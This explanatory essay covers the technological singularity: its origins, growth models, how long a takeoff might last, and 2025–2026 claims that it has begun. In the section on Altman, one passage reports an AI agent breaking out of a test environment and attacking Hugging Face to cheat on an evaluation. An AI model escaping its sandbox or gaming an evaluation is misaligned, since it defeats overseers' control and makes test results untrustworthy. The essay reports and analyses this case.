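# The technological singularity: how long it would last and what place it would have in history

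## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is a supposed transition, brought about by intelligence greater than human, after which earlier ways of understanding human affairs no longer work. Most writers expect machines to have this intelligence, though some allow for enhanced human brains or networks of people and computers. Public debate has mostly been about when the transition would happen. How long it would last and what place it would have in history are separate questions, and writers' answers depend a good deal on how they define the singularity.

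The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no proper value, often because the function grows without limit as it approaches that point. For example, the result of dividing 1 by a number keeps growing as the number shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero itself. Physicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity give an infinite density. Writers on technology have used it to suggest both a quantity that grows without limit and a place nobody can see into, two ideas with rather different implications for the future.

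### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Discussions of the technological singularity usually start with a sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by Stanislaw Ulam about his friend, who died in 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam mentions a conversation about ever faster technological progress and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

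Ulam's paraphrase is the only evidence of the remark, and he gave no date for the conversation and recorded no argument. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and turn to "entirely different things", so the remark may have been as much about what people would come to care about as about machines. It does not mention superhuman minds. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That would describe unpredictability well, but Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the term in this exact sense.

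The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition later writers often omit.

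Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute his argument, which is only about what would follow if someone built one. The argument is weakest where he claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His premises imply a series of better and better machines, but not how much better each one would be or how long it would take to build. They also allow a series in which the gains shrink and each machine takes longer to build than the last.

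Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, named the technological singularity, first using the phrase on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes a short piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the text in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a point that nobody can see into, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. Speaking partly as a novelist, he complained that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

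Vinge's longer statement came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that surpass people, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, whom he read as still thinking of normal progress. That seems the natural reading, given how little Ulam recorded. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

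Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and made acceleration central to it again. The book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil added trend lines: he estimated that the rate at which basic technical approaches replace one another doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. He claimed von Neumann as a forerunner and took him to be saying that progress is exponential, but Ulam's sentence contains only the phrase "ever accelerating", which fits a number of curves.

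Kurzweil's Singularity is also a merger of people with their machines. According to the publisher's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, AI will exceed human levels by the end of this decade and become "superintelligent" during the 2030s. The Singularity will follow by 2045, when people can connect their brains directly to AI. By Vinge's definition, the singularity would have arrived years before that, so Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are forecasts of different events.

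### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, takeoff

Good's ultraintelligent machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A program that only beats every chess player does not qualify, because the definition requires breadth. Speed alone may not be enough either. Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would produce even one human insight.

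An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. Good described this loop only in general terms. Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides it into three loops that AI might close at different times: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each cycle requires training a new model, and the chip-production loop has the longest, since each cycle requires building factories.

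Takeoff is the interval from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its length is the takeoff duration. The term applies regardless of how AI advances during that interval. Human engineers could produce superintelligence through several decades of ordinary research, which would be a takeoff without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also begin but run out of easy improvements before reaching superintelligence.

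### Three schools

By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to sort them. He found three schools of thought and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each (Yudkowsky, 2007).

Kurzweil is the best-known member of the accelerating-change school, whose core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The school's stronger claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

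Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the Event Horizon. A plainer name is the prediction horizon, the supposed limit beyond which people cannot foresee what greater intelligences will do. The school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

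The intelligence-explosion school began with I. J. Good. Its core claim is that when minds can improve minds, they create a feedback loop. The strong version claims that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it hits any physical limit.

Each of these claims could be true while another is false. If computing, medicine and materials kept improving faster every decade for a century, but nobody ever built a mind better than a human one, there would be accelerating change without an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. If the trends in chips flattened, and some years later one laboratory found an algorithm that let a system design its own successors quickly, there would be an intelligence explosion that could not have been predicted by extrapolating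 those trends. If a superhuman mind made plans nobody could follow but took twenty years of hard work to improve at all, there would be a prediction horizon without an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Anyone who extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to say what 2099 will be like is predicting what a greater mind will do, which is impossible if there is a prediction horizon. They are also assuming that the greater mind will improve chips no faster than people did, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky listed himself among the advocates of the explosion, so his classification comes from a party to the dispute, but the conflict he describes exists whichever side is right.

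The schools help in interpreting statements from 2026, when the word entered business news. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI can now improve itself. In December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and described full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself with no human help) as a button still to be pressed. Sanders (2026) reported those remarks in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* and noted that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold.

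Between the two, in October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, quotes Vinge but describes AI speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports much the same usage among Silicon Valley's leaders. This usage is closest to accelerating change, and Clark's evidence fits it: AI systems proposing solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, helping to design drugs and viruses, and operating laboratory equipment. That evidence leaves open whether Vinge's condition, a mind greater than human, has been met.

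### When it begins and how long it lasts

Most of the famous predictions are arrival dates. Good put the start of the transition in the twentieth century, and Vinge put it between 2005 and 2030. These dates don't indicate how long the transition would last, since any arrival date can go with any duration. The years in this table are invented.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | Begins in 2028, over in three weeks | Begins in 2028, over in 2068 |
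| **Late** | Begins in 2090, over in three weeks | Begins in 2090, over in 2130 |

People would experience the four cases very differently. In the late and short case, governments have more than sixty years to prepare but almost no time to correct a mistake once the singularity starts. In the soon and long case, they have hardly any time to prepare, but then have forty years to notice what is going wrong and change course. Evidence about when the singularity starts is not evidence about how long it lasts, or vice versa, unless a further argument connects the two. Clark may be right that it began in 2026, but it could still last a month or half a century.

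### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about how long the singularity would last use a few simple curves. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days on a lake. The owner leaves when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the area by 128. An exponential curve still has a finite value at every date.

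In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, the quantity 1/(100 − t), where t is time in years, starts at 0.01 and doubles at t = 50, again at t = 75 and again at t = 87.5. The doubling times are 50, 25 and 12.5 years, each half the one before. Their total never exceeds 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same starting value and the same first doubling time.

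| Year (t) | Exponential, doubling every 50 years | Hyperbola, 1/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 75 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 87.5 | 0.034 | 0.080 |
| 99 | 0.039 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.040 | infinite |

The difference comes from how strongly size feeds back into growth. In exponential growth the yearly increase is proportional to the size x, or dx/dt = kx, so a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast and takes the same time to double. For this hyperbola dx/dt = x², so a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast and doubles in half the time.

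Some curves lie between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If successive doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the total time increases without limit, so the curve does not reach infinity at any date. Growth that overtakes every exponential is called super-exponential, whether or not it reaches infinity. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, is super-exponential but stays finite at every date. His book, the best known about the Singularity, therefore contains no mathematical singularity. He says that growth rates in his account stay finite and only look like a rupture to people who have not been enhanced.

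When a growth model reaches infinity at a finite date, the infinity comes from the formula. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "Singularity" to the point where a function breaks down, which is an accurate description. If the size of the world economy in year t were 1/(100 − t), for example, output would grow towards infinity as year 100 approached, then turn negative, reaching −0.02 in year 150. No one expects negative output, and no one should expect infinite output either, because energy, materials and people are all finite. A hyperbola fitted to past data does show that growth cannot follow the same rule all the way to the predicted date, so something the model leaves out must take over before then.

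The rule might stop holding early, say at year 80, so that growth levels off and nothing very strange happens. Or it might hold until year 99, when the quantity would be a hundred times its starting value, having grown more than twelvefold in the last eleven and a half years. The data up to year 80 would be the same in both cases.

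## A moment, a period or a moving boundary

A growth curve alone doesn't show when a transition begins or ends, so anyone dating the singularity has to define its start and end. Some writers picture it as a moment and others as a period. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks it is more like a boundary that stays just ahead of anyone looking for it. The choice matters more than it used to, because several heads of AI companies said in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had already begun. Whether they could be right depends on which of these they mean.

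### A moment

In his 1993 paper, Vinge said the singularity would probably come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far", because an intellectual runaway would drive it. He did not estimate how long it would last. He asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event that sets it off, but mostly left the question open. He answered that people will be in what he called the Post-Human era, for which his only analogy was the rise of humankind. He also mentioned fiction by Greg Bear in which the major changes take a matter of hours.

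On this view, the singularity begins on the day a mind greater than any human one starts working. Its end is harder to date. Vinge expected the new era to be under way within weeks, but he also thought that developments people had put "a million years" off would probably happen in the next century. The singularity would be over almost at once, but its consequences would keep arriving for a hundred years. Fifty years in, it would be fair to say either that the singularity was still happening or that it had ended.

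Vinge thought people would not see the moment coming, even though talk of a singularity would be common by then. The researchers responsible might be surprised too, and he imagined one of them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Afterwards it would be hard to miss. If enough everyday objects contained networked computers, people might feel that all their machines had woken up together.

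The singularity would have a definite first day only if a machine went from below human level to above it in one step, and some of Vinge's other routes don't work like that. He thought that computers were already making their users more capable, a process he called intelligence amplification, and that most of the developers involved did not see their work that way. He also suggested that the Internet might bring about the singularity first. If people and their computers became superhuman together through thousands of small improvements, it would not happen on any particular day. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, called the singularity a "transition", which at least allows it some length.

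Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, has a different reason for doubting that the singularity will have a first day. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he points out that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines have advanced much further on some than on others. If machines overtake people at chess in one decade, at proving theorems in another and at plumbing in a third, each skill has its own date and there is no obvious reason to pick one. But people who believe in an intelligence explosion would pick the date when machines become better than people at AI research, since that skill would speed up progress in all the others.

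Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left as of December 2026. In the abstract of his paper, he predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023, but he gave the window in the text so that nobody could accuse him of vagueness.

### A period

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as "a future period", which should have a start date and an end date, but he is famous for a single date, 2045. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts human-level AI in 2029 and says that by the early 2030s machines will do more computing than all living human brains. It dates the Singularity to 2045, when Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

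If the period runs from human-level AI to 2045, it lasts sixteen years. If it starts in 2045, he gives no end date, and the next stage in his scheme is intelligence spreading through the universe. The second reading is probably closer to the book, but the first is closer to what most people want to know, which is how long the change would take.

It is unclear what would happen in 2045 that did not happen in 2044. If machine intelligence keeps pace with Kurzweil's yearly doubling, it would be half a billion times the human total in 2044, a billion times in 2045 and two billion times in 2046, so only the round number sets 2045 apart. He also expects people to change gradually, as implants take over more of the work of their brains, so an individual's change might have no clear starting day either. People in the 2040s could tell that life was very different from what they remembered, but they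 would know that the Singularity had started in 2045 only from the date in Kurzweil's book.

Kurzweil kept to these dates in his 2024 sequel, so on his schedule the singularity has not begun. His critics and reporters have tended to describe his period as a moment. Marcus quotes a *TIME* interview which describes Kurzweil's singularity as "a moment when humans merge with AI" through brain-computer interfaces, although only the words "much smarter" there are Kurzweil's own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, says Kurzweil's version involves "an unmistakable break". That seems wrong, or at least one-sided, because Kurzweil's own curve has no break.

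### A boundary that recedes

Kelly makes his argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on his blog, The Technium, in 2006 and reposted about twenty years later. An exponential curve drawn on ordinary graph paper and ending at the present has a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise at the right-hand edge, so it looks as though something enormous is about to happen. A curve ending in 1800 would have the same shape, with the steep part in 1800. Kelly credits Philip Winston with a set of pictures showing that when the curve is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical flattens out and a new vertical part appears at the new edge.

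If something doubles every ten years, then at any date, half of everything achieved so far came in the last ten years, three-quarters came in the last twenty, and the next ten years will add as much as all of history before them. This is as true in 1800 as in 2000, so it doesn't make either year special. Kelly concludes that the singularity "is always near", and that it is a phantom anyone will see when looking back along an exponential curve.

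This is a good argument against locating the singularity where the curve gets steep, but it has two limits that Kelly doesn't discuss.

The argument that the singularity is a moving boundary only works for exponential growth. On the hyperbola 1/(100 − t), observers in year 50 and in year 87.5 would measure different doubling times, but both could calculate that the curve becomes infinite in year 100. That date stays fixed and gets closer as time passes. Whether the boundary moves therefore depends on whether doubling times are constant or shrinking, which people can measure without waiting to see what happens.

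The other limit is that a threshold doesn't recede, even on an exponential. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 1,000 just before the end of the tenth year, regardless of who is watching or how the graph is drawn. Vinge's singularity is such a threshold because it depends on how capable the best minds are, not on how steep the curve looks. Kelly separately questions whether this threshold can be reached. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but cannot build a mind cleverer than its own, and he says it is only an assumption that human beings can. If they can't, Vinge's singularity will never happen, because of the limits of human ability rather than the way exponential graphs look.

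Kelly's other main claim is that people inside such a transition cannot perceive it. He jokingly imagines someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago excitedly telling a baffled group that they are all talking. This could never have happened, because nobody was in a position to notice language arriving. The writer Esther Dyson told him that people have a similar experience every day when they wake up, because they understand what happened only when they look back and had no idea in the dream that they could wake.

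Here Kelly thinks a real change to a new level is coming, and no longer says that the singularity is an illusion. He expects life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years while the change gathers, and people to realise slowly afterwards that it has taken place. In his reposting note, he allows that it may already have happened. On this view the change may have a first day and a last day, but only later generations could identify them.

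Kelly's claim that people won't notice the change assumes the change will be slow. Language presumably developed over many generations, so nobody who spoke it well could remember a time before it. If a transition took ten years, nearly everyone would remember life before it and could compare. Kelly therefore can't use his claim as evidence that the change will be slow.

### Sam Altman: past it, in it and on the eve of it

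The best-known declaration that the singularity has begun is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His evidence was that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that scientists were reporting being two or three times as productive as before, and that researchers were using AI to do AI research. He called this last practice "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without help. He also predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did.

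Altman evidently had a long period in mind. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", that each wonder soon becomes routine, and that gradual changes will add up to something big when people look back in a few decades. He said progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

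Kelly and Altman both observe that an exponential curve looks the same from every point, but they draw opposite conclusions. Kelly infers that there is no singularity to be in, while Altman reassures his readers that they are in one and that it feels fine. Such a smooth curve doesn't provide the threshold that Altman assumes in his opening sentence, so its appearance in June 2025 can't show that anyone had just crossed one.

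The event horizon of a black hole is the surface past which nothing can get back out, and the singularity lies further in. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing as they crossed the horizon, so the metaphor suits Altman's picture of ordinary life continuing. But it also implies that there is no way back, and his essay gives no reason to think that people could not stop or reverse the development of AI. Marcus says they still could, and that they keep accelerating mainly out of greed. Fortune (2025) described a heated debate over Altman's claim on social media. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for setting out his views but accused him of persuading people that everything would be fine when the default was that it would not. He was objecting to the word "gentle", and his objection doesn't settle whether the takeoff had started.

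Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he followed his remark about being in the singularity with "This is the moment." The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that this made Altman's claim easier to believe, but Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not. Jackson thinks escaping from the test environment would be one part of the singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

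Jackson's test is stricter than most. Neither Vinge's nor Good's definition requires a superhuman mind to choose its own goals, and Good hoped that it would be docile. But the episode doesn't meet the looser definitions either, because skilled people also break into computer systems.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) adds that as of August the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The article also says that a fast intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and governments have to acquire expertise. This makes the transition harder to date, since it might begin and end years later for a bus driver than for an AI researcher.

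Within eighteen months, Altman had placed humanity past the event horizon, then in the singularity, and then, in December, on the eve of it. The first and third claims are compatible, since anything falling into a black hole passes the horizon before it reaches the singularity. But humanity cannot be in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December. He most likely uses the word loosely, for a long period of rapid progress whose start and end he has never specified. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed the problem with this in July. If the change begins while daily life still seems normal, any new capability can count as another sign that it has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence that it hasn't.

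Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, speaks more cautiously of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Marcus calls that description "safer". It is also vaguer, because the early stage it describes has no clear boundary and could last a long time.

### Elon Musk's announcements

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has repeatedly announced the singularity. LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he told Peter Diamandis's *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". He cited exponential growth in AI from better algorithms, chips and data. Electrek (2026) quotes him saying around the same time that "2026 is the year of the Singularity".

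At the end of January, Musk responded to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, with the comment "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Within one month, he had described the singularity both as a point and as something with early stages. If energy is the measure, the later stages are a very long way off, since the Sun puts out roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. In July, according to Axios, he gave a plainer reason for saying the singularity had begun: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

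*Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) records Musk's strongest statement, made on 22 November 2026, as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." According to a post on the Free Republic forum, he was replying to the science communicator Liv Boeree, and he welcomed his readers to the singularity again that day because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. Such a product improvement would not count as the singularity under any definition in use since 1965.

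The other ground was much more serious. 凤凰网's *马斯克称AI证明黎曼猜想令人震撼，但完整证明尚未公开* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says Musk had just called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis another stunning achievement of superintelligence. He also correctly explained that the proof is useful because many theorems assume the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption.

Critics often answer Musk by pointing to his record. Electrek notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. It also suggests that he had an interest in exciting investors while Tesla's sales were falling. Marcus traces Musk's singularity talk back to 2017. These are good reasons not to take his word for it, but they don't justify ignoring the proof, which does not depend on him.

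### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in about six weeks with the company's AI model Claude. He released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

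The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, one week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky also gives the best argument for connecting the proof with the singularity. He says that over three decades people had named this result in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can accuse AI companies of picking a famous problem that happened to be easy for machines. The methods behind the proof should work for anything that a computer can test conclusively, including making better AI.

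Even so, Yudkowsky does not say that the singularity has arrived. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, when a weapon needs 90. The worry is what the same process could produce next, and how soon. That depends mainly on whether AI research is as testable as mathematics. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better model requires an experiment, which takes time and computing power. Some of the qualities people want in a model are also hard to score.

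Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, went further than Yudkowsky and took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was on its way. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports that he called the coming year decisive and opposed any handover of society to AI. His former colleague Yann LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. According to Zoom Tech's French podcast *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, LeCun's reason is that current systems cannot do practical things that a child picks up naturally, and he thinks language models will never get there without a different design that learns how the physical world behaves.

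LeCun has the stronger argument about the definition, because superintelligence requires breadth and the proof is a success in one field. But his argument is weaker against Yudkowsky, because a system could be hopeless at driving and still be better than people at designing its successor. Marcus's test has a similar weakness, since it measures breadth, which an intelligence explosion might not need in order to start. He listed ten things that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do, and judged that current AI could do at most two. He made that count in the summer, before the autumn's results.

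The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a doubtful first glimpse of Vinge's prediction horizon, because Alpöge caused much of its obscurity and people were soon catching up, at least on this problem. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians could confirm that the proof was right but could hardly read it. Alpöge admitted that he had made it as long as possible because he found big numbers funny, and he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Within a week Luke Sernau and collaborators had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to VentureBeat, and readable explanations were starting to appear.

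VentureBeat concludes that this is "not yet" a post-human singularity, because people still set the agenda, supply the first ideas and interpret the results, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It does not specify which threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, is more definite and asks whether the beginning might look like six days in November. His examples include the Riemann proof, rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, which Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart, and a historian who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. These events are evidence that research in some fields has become much faster, as someone who pictures the singularity as a period of accelerating change would expect near its start.

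The claims that the singularity has begun are poor evidence that it is a moment. Altman's essay implies a start no later than June 2025, Musk's podcast interview implies one by January 2026, and Bauschard's list implies one in late November 2026, a spread of seventeen months. If the singularity had begun in June 2025 and were as quick as Vinge's question suggests, it would have been over by that autumn, and nobody would still be arguing about whether it had started. Either it had not begun by June 2025, or it is much slower than Vinge imagined. Musk's announcement of 22 November 2026 can still be tested in the same way. If superintelligence arrived that week and the transition takes only a month or two, the post-human era should be obvious to everyone by the end of January 2027.

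## The argument that the transition would be short

The usual reason for expecting a short transition is that machines would speed up the work of making better machines. Vinge put this in a sentence in 1993: once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will probably create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Machines can do AI research.
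2. Better machines do it faster.
3. So each round of improvement, in which one generation of machines builds the next, takes less time than the round before.
4. So the whole series, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, takes little time.

The evidence that machines can do AI research became much stronger during 2026. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI estimates that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who work on the most advanced AI, because machines can be copied.

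Some people doubt that this is the start of a feedback loop. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers think AI tools in research are about as mundane as modern programming languages or spreadsheets. That comparison looks weaker after the August figures, since AI was doing some of the work under high-level supervision, which a spreadsheet cannot do. But people were still doing most of the work, and they may slow down the rest.

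Better machines might not finish each round of design sooner. The argument assumes that their speed rises faster than the difficulty of designing their successors. If each generation works twice as fast as the last but needs three times as much work to design its successor, each round takes 50% longer than the one before.

Even if every round is shorter than the one before, the total may not be short. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit: ten take about three years, a thousand take seven and a half, and a million take more than fourteen. The transition is short only if the rounds shrink by a large fraction each time or if a few of them are enough.

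### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

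His time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable, and noted that some would say "within days" for the last step, but he chose decades to be conservative. His stated conclusion is therefore compatible with a takeoff of several decades, and a critic who doubts only that it would take weeks does not disagree with him.

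Chalmers's step from AI+ to superintelligence depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Like Good's argument, the thesis does not specify how long each generation takes. To conclude that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds a separate premise, that machines at this stage will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

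He therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, in which faster processors make faster designers, who make still faster processors. Either could happen without the other. A speed explosion alone might produce machines that did a thousand years of thinking in a day but were no cleverer than a good engineer. If only an intelligence explosion occurred, each machine might be far more intelligent than the last and still need thirty years to build the next.

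Gains in speed and intelligence work well together. Chalmers imagines that after every two years of its own working time, a machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Each generation then takes half as much calendar time as the last, so within four years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. He doesn't think physics would allow this to continue indefinitely, but he thinks it might continue far beyond human ability.

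The transition in his example would be short even if the machines stopped getting faster early on. He suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a possible standard for superintelligence, and at 10 per cent a generation that takes 49 generations. If speed improved throughout, the last machines would be more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first, which is hard to believe. If speed stopped improving after ten generations, at about a thousand times the original, each later generation would take about 17 hours, and the remaining 39 would take four weeks. The whole transition would then last about four years and one month, provided that building a new generation never means waiting for a factory or a slow experiment.

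Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis. If a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. He guesses that the gains are more likely to grow, because small differences in ability between people can have very large effects. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would not have. This argument is fairly weak, because one inventor's success doesn't show how difficult the next invention will be. Chalmers also points out that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

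The self-improving ability might also be narrow. Machines might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at science or at making peace. Chalmers thinks enough abilities would improve together to make an explosion interesting, but regards this as an open question.

Chalmers uses "defeaters" for anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives, since people might decide not to build such machines, governments might ban them, or the machines themselves might conclude that successors were not in their interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would try to prevent an intelligence explosion, they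 generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then produce one first.

Chalmers introduces defeaters to explain why there might be no singularity, but defeaters could also prolong one. If a ban began after AI+ and collapsed ten years later, it would add ten years to the takeoff, whatever the machines could have done in that time.

### Each doubling in half the time

Chalmers traces the idea of a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI became a research field. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only people are working on it, and that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. On these assumptions, the cost halves every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as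 human ones.

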